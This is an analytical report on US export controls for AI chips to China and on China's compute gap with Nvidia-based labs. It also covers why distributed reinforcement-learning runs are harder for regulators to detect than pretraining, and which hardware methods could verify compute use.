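Shortly after IFP's article appeared, the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China would breach the supercomputer rule. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The Trump administration then cleared the chip for sale again, but by then the Chinese government was warning companies against using it.

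In January 2026, BIS opened the way for a much better chip. Its rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with case-by-case review. The change applies to exports from the United States to China of chips below two limits, one for TPP and one for memory bandwidth:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB per second |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
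| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| *Limit for case-by-case review* | *21,000* | *6.5* |
| GB200 | about 40,000 | 8.0 |

BIS adopted the kind of measure that IFP proposed, but set the limit high enough to allow exports of the H200. That chip can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second as the H20 and has 20% more memory bandwidth, so a Chinese lab could use it for both pretraining and rollouts.

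Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and they can't delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips. The Chinese buyer has to check who uses the chips remotely. Before export, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment for arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The condition on delays may be hard to meet during a memory shortage, since each H200 carries 141 GB of HBM.

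The volume of sales matters more than the change in procedure. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. That many chips would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company doesn't have to import a chip to use it, because it can rent one in another country. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold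 is 12 million TPP in total:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 GB200 chips would also reach the threshold. Reflection used more than 10,000 GPUs for Beam's RL training, so the threshold is low enough to cover large RL runs as well as pretraining. It applies to the compute a customer gets, whether the customer uses it to train models or to serve users. But it measures only arithmetic, so it limits rollouts less tightly than pretraining.

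The rule also counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. Testing each building separately would catch pretraining but could miss rollouts.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change the details. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Some of the chips that Chinese companies had been renting went to other customers, which helped bring down rents elsewhere.

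Leicht had considered renting H20s to Chinese companies as a compromise between selling the chips and banning them. He liked the idea but doubted that China would rely on foreign data centres that someone could switch off at any moment. The November rule shows that his doubt was reasonable.

Oddly, BIS will now consider applications to ship H200s to China, where their use is hard to track, while it restricts rentals in countries where American suppliers can check on their customers more easily. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs "know your customer" checks, in which providers verify who is using their chips, to learn how China uses compute. Licence applications under the new rule could provide some of that information.

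Congress may tighten the controls further. The Washington Sun reported that in early December 2026, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill and wanted President Trump's approval first.

### How far behind is China?

The Chinese lab Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the company's worst case, since BIS could still grant some licences, but it suggests that Chinese-made chips can't yet replace the chips it rents overseas.

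In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the rooftop cooling units at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated that four buildings there can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers. Three of the four were running, with about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips that add up to 81,000 H100 equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000).

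The central estimate of Horinger's capacity is about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Only two of the other Chinese sites the researchers reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The researchers expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China has plenty of electricity, but Chinese chips use it less efficiently. With OpenAI's end-of-2025 mix of chips, 286 megawatts would run about 270,000 H100e. Horinger would have far less computing power than that, even with its fourth building running.

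Total production is also low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia. The main constraint is HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The shortage has shaped Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, when a model reads its input, and gave it slower memory that is easier to get. The 950DT is for decoding, when the model generates its output, and uses HBM, which is scarce but has two and a half times the bandwidth.

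Chinese chips are already useful for inference. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* earlier described Chinese chips as running popular models and starting to power training runs.

Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to unstable and poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

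The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, the software problem is smaller than DeepSeek's experience suggests, but the chip shortage remains.

### Is the gap smaller in RL than in pretraining?

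Pretraining depends mostly on arithmetic and decoding mostly on memory bandwidth, so the output of each can be compared separately. The last column below combines them for a whole RL step, using the earlier example in which generating rollouts takes 73% of the time on Nvidia's chips and updating the model takes 27%.

| Huawei's output | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth | Nvidia's lead in RL |
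|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 26 times | about 18 times | about 20 times |
| 2026, Chinese-made HBM only | nearly 200 times | 71 times | about 105 times |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 100 times | 32 times | about 50 times |

Most of the figures for arithmetic and bandwidth are Epoch AI's median estimates. The figure of 18 comes from multiplying Epoch's estimate of each chip's production by that chip's bandwidth.

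The gap is therefore smaller in RL, though only modestly so in 2026, because half of Huawei's chips have the slower memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, Nvidia's lead in RL is about half its lead in pretraining, but still 50-fold. The lead could be larger in practice, since agents do a lot of prefill and Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips. Comparing only the two companies also leaves out other chips that Chinese labs can use, including those from other Chinese designers and the Nvidia chips they already have.

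Labs could do more RL with those Nvidia chips if they used Chinese chips for rollouts, as Li, Nie and colleagues did in their mixed pools. If rollouts take 73% of the chip time and a lab moves all of them to Chinese chips, its Nvidia chips can handle the updates for nearly four times as much RL. The lab would need enough Chinese chips to run those rollouts and also serve its customers.

Price also favours using Huawei's chips for rollouts. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese lab would therefore lose much less by using Huawei chips for RL than for pretraining, assuming it could buy enough of them.

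A smaller gap in RL compute won't necessarily produce equally good models. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from RL. A lab that can't pretrain at the frontier would get less from each rollout, but it could start from someone else's open model.

### Why large RL runs are harder to find

RL can spread over several sites because the chips that generate rollouts exchange little data with the chips that update the model. In contrast, two sites that pretrain a model together with the usual methods have to combine their corrections to every weight at each step. For a model with 32 billion parameters, whose weights fill 61 GB, each site would have to send about 6 GB per second if a step takes 10 seconds and the corrections take up as much space as the weights.

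In RL, a site that only generates rollouts needs one new copy of the weights per update. Steps in Olmo 3's training lasted about 1,000 seconds, so sending the weights would take an average of only 0.06 GB per second, or a hundredth as much. The text the site sends back is far smaller than the weights.

The shift weakens oversight that relies on finding very large clusters. The US reporting rule that President Trump revoked in 2025 also covered clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. A rule like this covers pretraining clusters, but many sites that generate rollouts would be too small or too loosely connected to count.

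A regulator could instead add up all the compute each company uses. The November export rule does some of this by counting linked data centres together. But labs such as OpenAI rent from several suppliers, and no single supplier knows the total.

A regulator that knew the total compute still wouldn't know how much of it went into training. Measurements of a data centre's power or network traffic may not distinguish training rollouts from answers to customers. To tell them apart, the regulator would probably need the lab's records of which model is running and who receives the text.

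### What still needs concentrated hardware

Pretraining a frontier model still requires large clusters with very fast networks. Nesov projects that the largest pretraining run in 2028 will use about 3 GW, roughly ten times the AI capacity of the four buildings at Horinger. Construction on that scale takes years and is visible in satellite images. Some researchers are developing ways to train models across distant sites. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts such methods among the main threats to compute-based oversight.

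The updates in an RL run also need closely connected chips, though fewer of them. In Beam's training, 18% of the GPUs did the updates. A cluster that only does updates could therefore be much smaller than a pretraining cluster and harder to notice.

Rollouts from the largest models also need some concentration of chips, because they run best on racks with large scale-up domains. A lab can place these racks in different cities, but it can't cheaply replace them with older servers. Sales of the newest racks are therefore a useful sign of who can run RL on frontier models, though they don't show what each buyer does with the racks.

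A regulator that finds a large pretraining run also gets some warning that RL will follow, since the lab needs a pretrained model before it can start RL. The regulator will know less about how long the RL will last, because a lab can keep improving the same model for months after pretraining ends.

### Using the hardware to check

Governments mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK had no independent technical way to confirm those figures. He reviewed 20 ways that hardware could help, and the main methods for monitoring are at very different stages:

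| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customer used which chips, and for how long | Already available |
| Facility power readings | Roughly how much computing a site does | Available for rough estimates |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Available where the operator cooperates |
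| Customer identity checks | Who is behind an account | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | How much arithmetic each chip has done | Needs research and development |

Billing records are the most useful place to start because cloud companies already collect them. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out labs that own their chips.

Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model. But the software was distinguishing AI training from other kinds of computing, so the tests don't show whether it can tell a rollout from a customer's request. Accuracy also falls when training is spread across providers.

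A meter that counts FLOP would have a different weakness, because it would record the arithmetic correctly but give a poor idea of how many chips the run occupied. In the example where rollouts take 73% of chip time, they account for only 25% of the FLOP. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory access and data transfers, and combining them would describe RL better. But these counters are there to help engineers find faults, and Ansari considers them too weak to rely on against an operator who wants to mislead.

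Export enforcement has the simpler task of finding out what country a chip is in. IFP recommends a system that measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply to a server in a known place shows that the chip is nearby. IFP says the system needs no new hardware and suggests easing export restrictions on chips that have it, to encourage manufacturers to add it. The method could help find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show whether a chip is training a model.

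Ansari argues that hardware checks don't have to be impossible to defeat. He thinks AI hardware should meet a standard similar to that of nuclear inspectors' seals, which show whether someone has opened a container. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began at the start of 2027, the meters would become common between mid-2032 and 2035, so any tracking of large runs before the end of 2028 will have to rely on company records, satellite images and power data.
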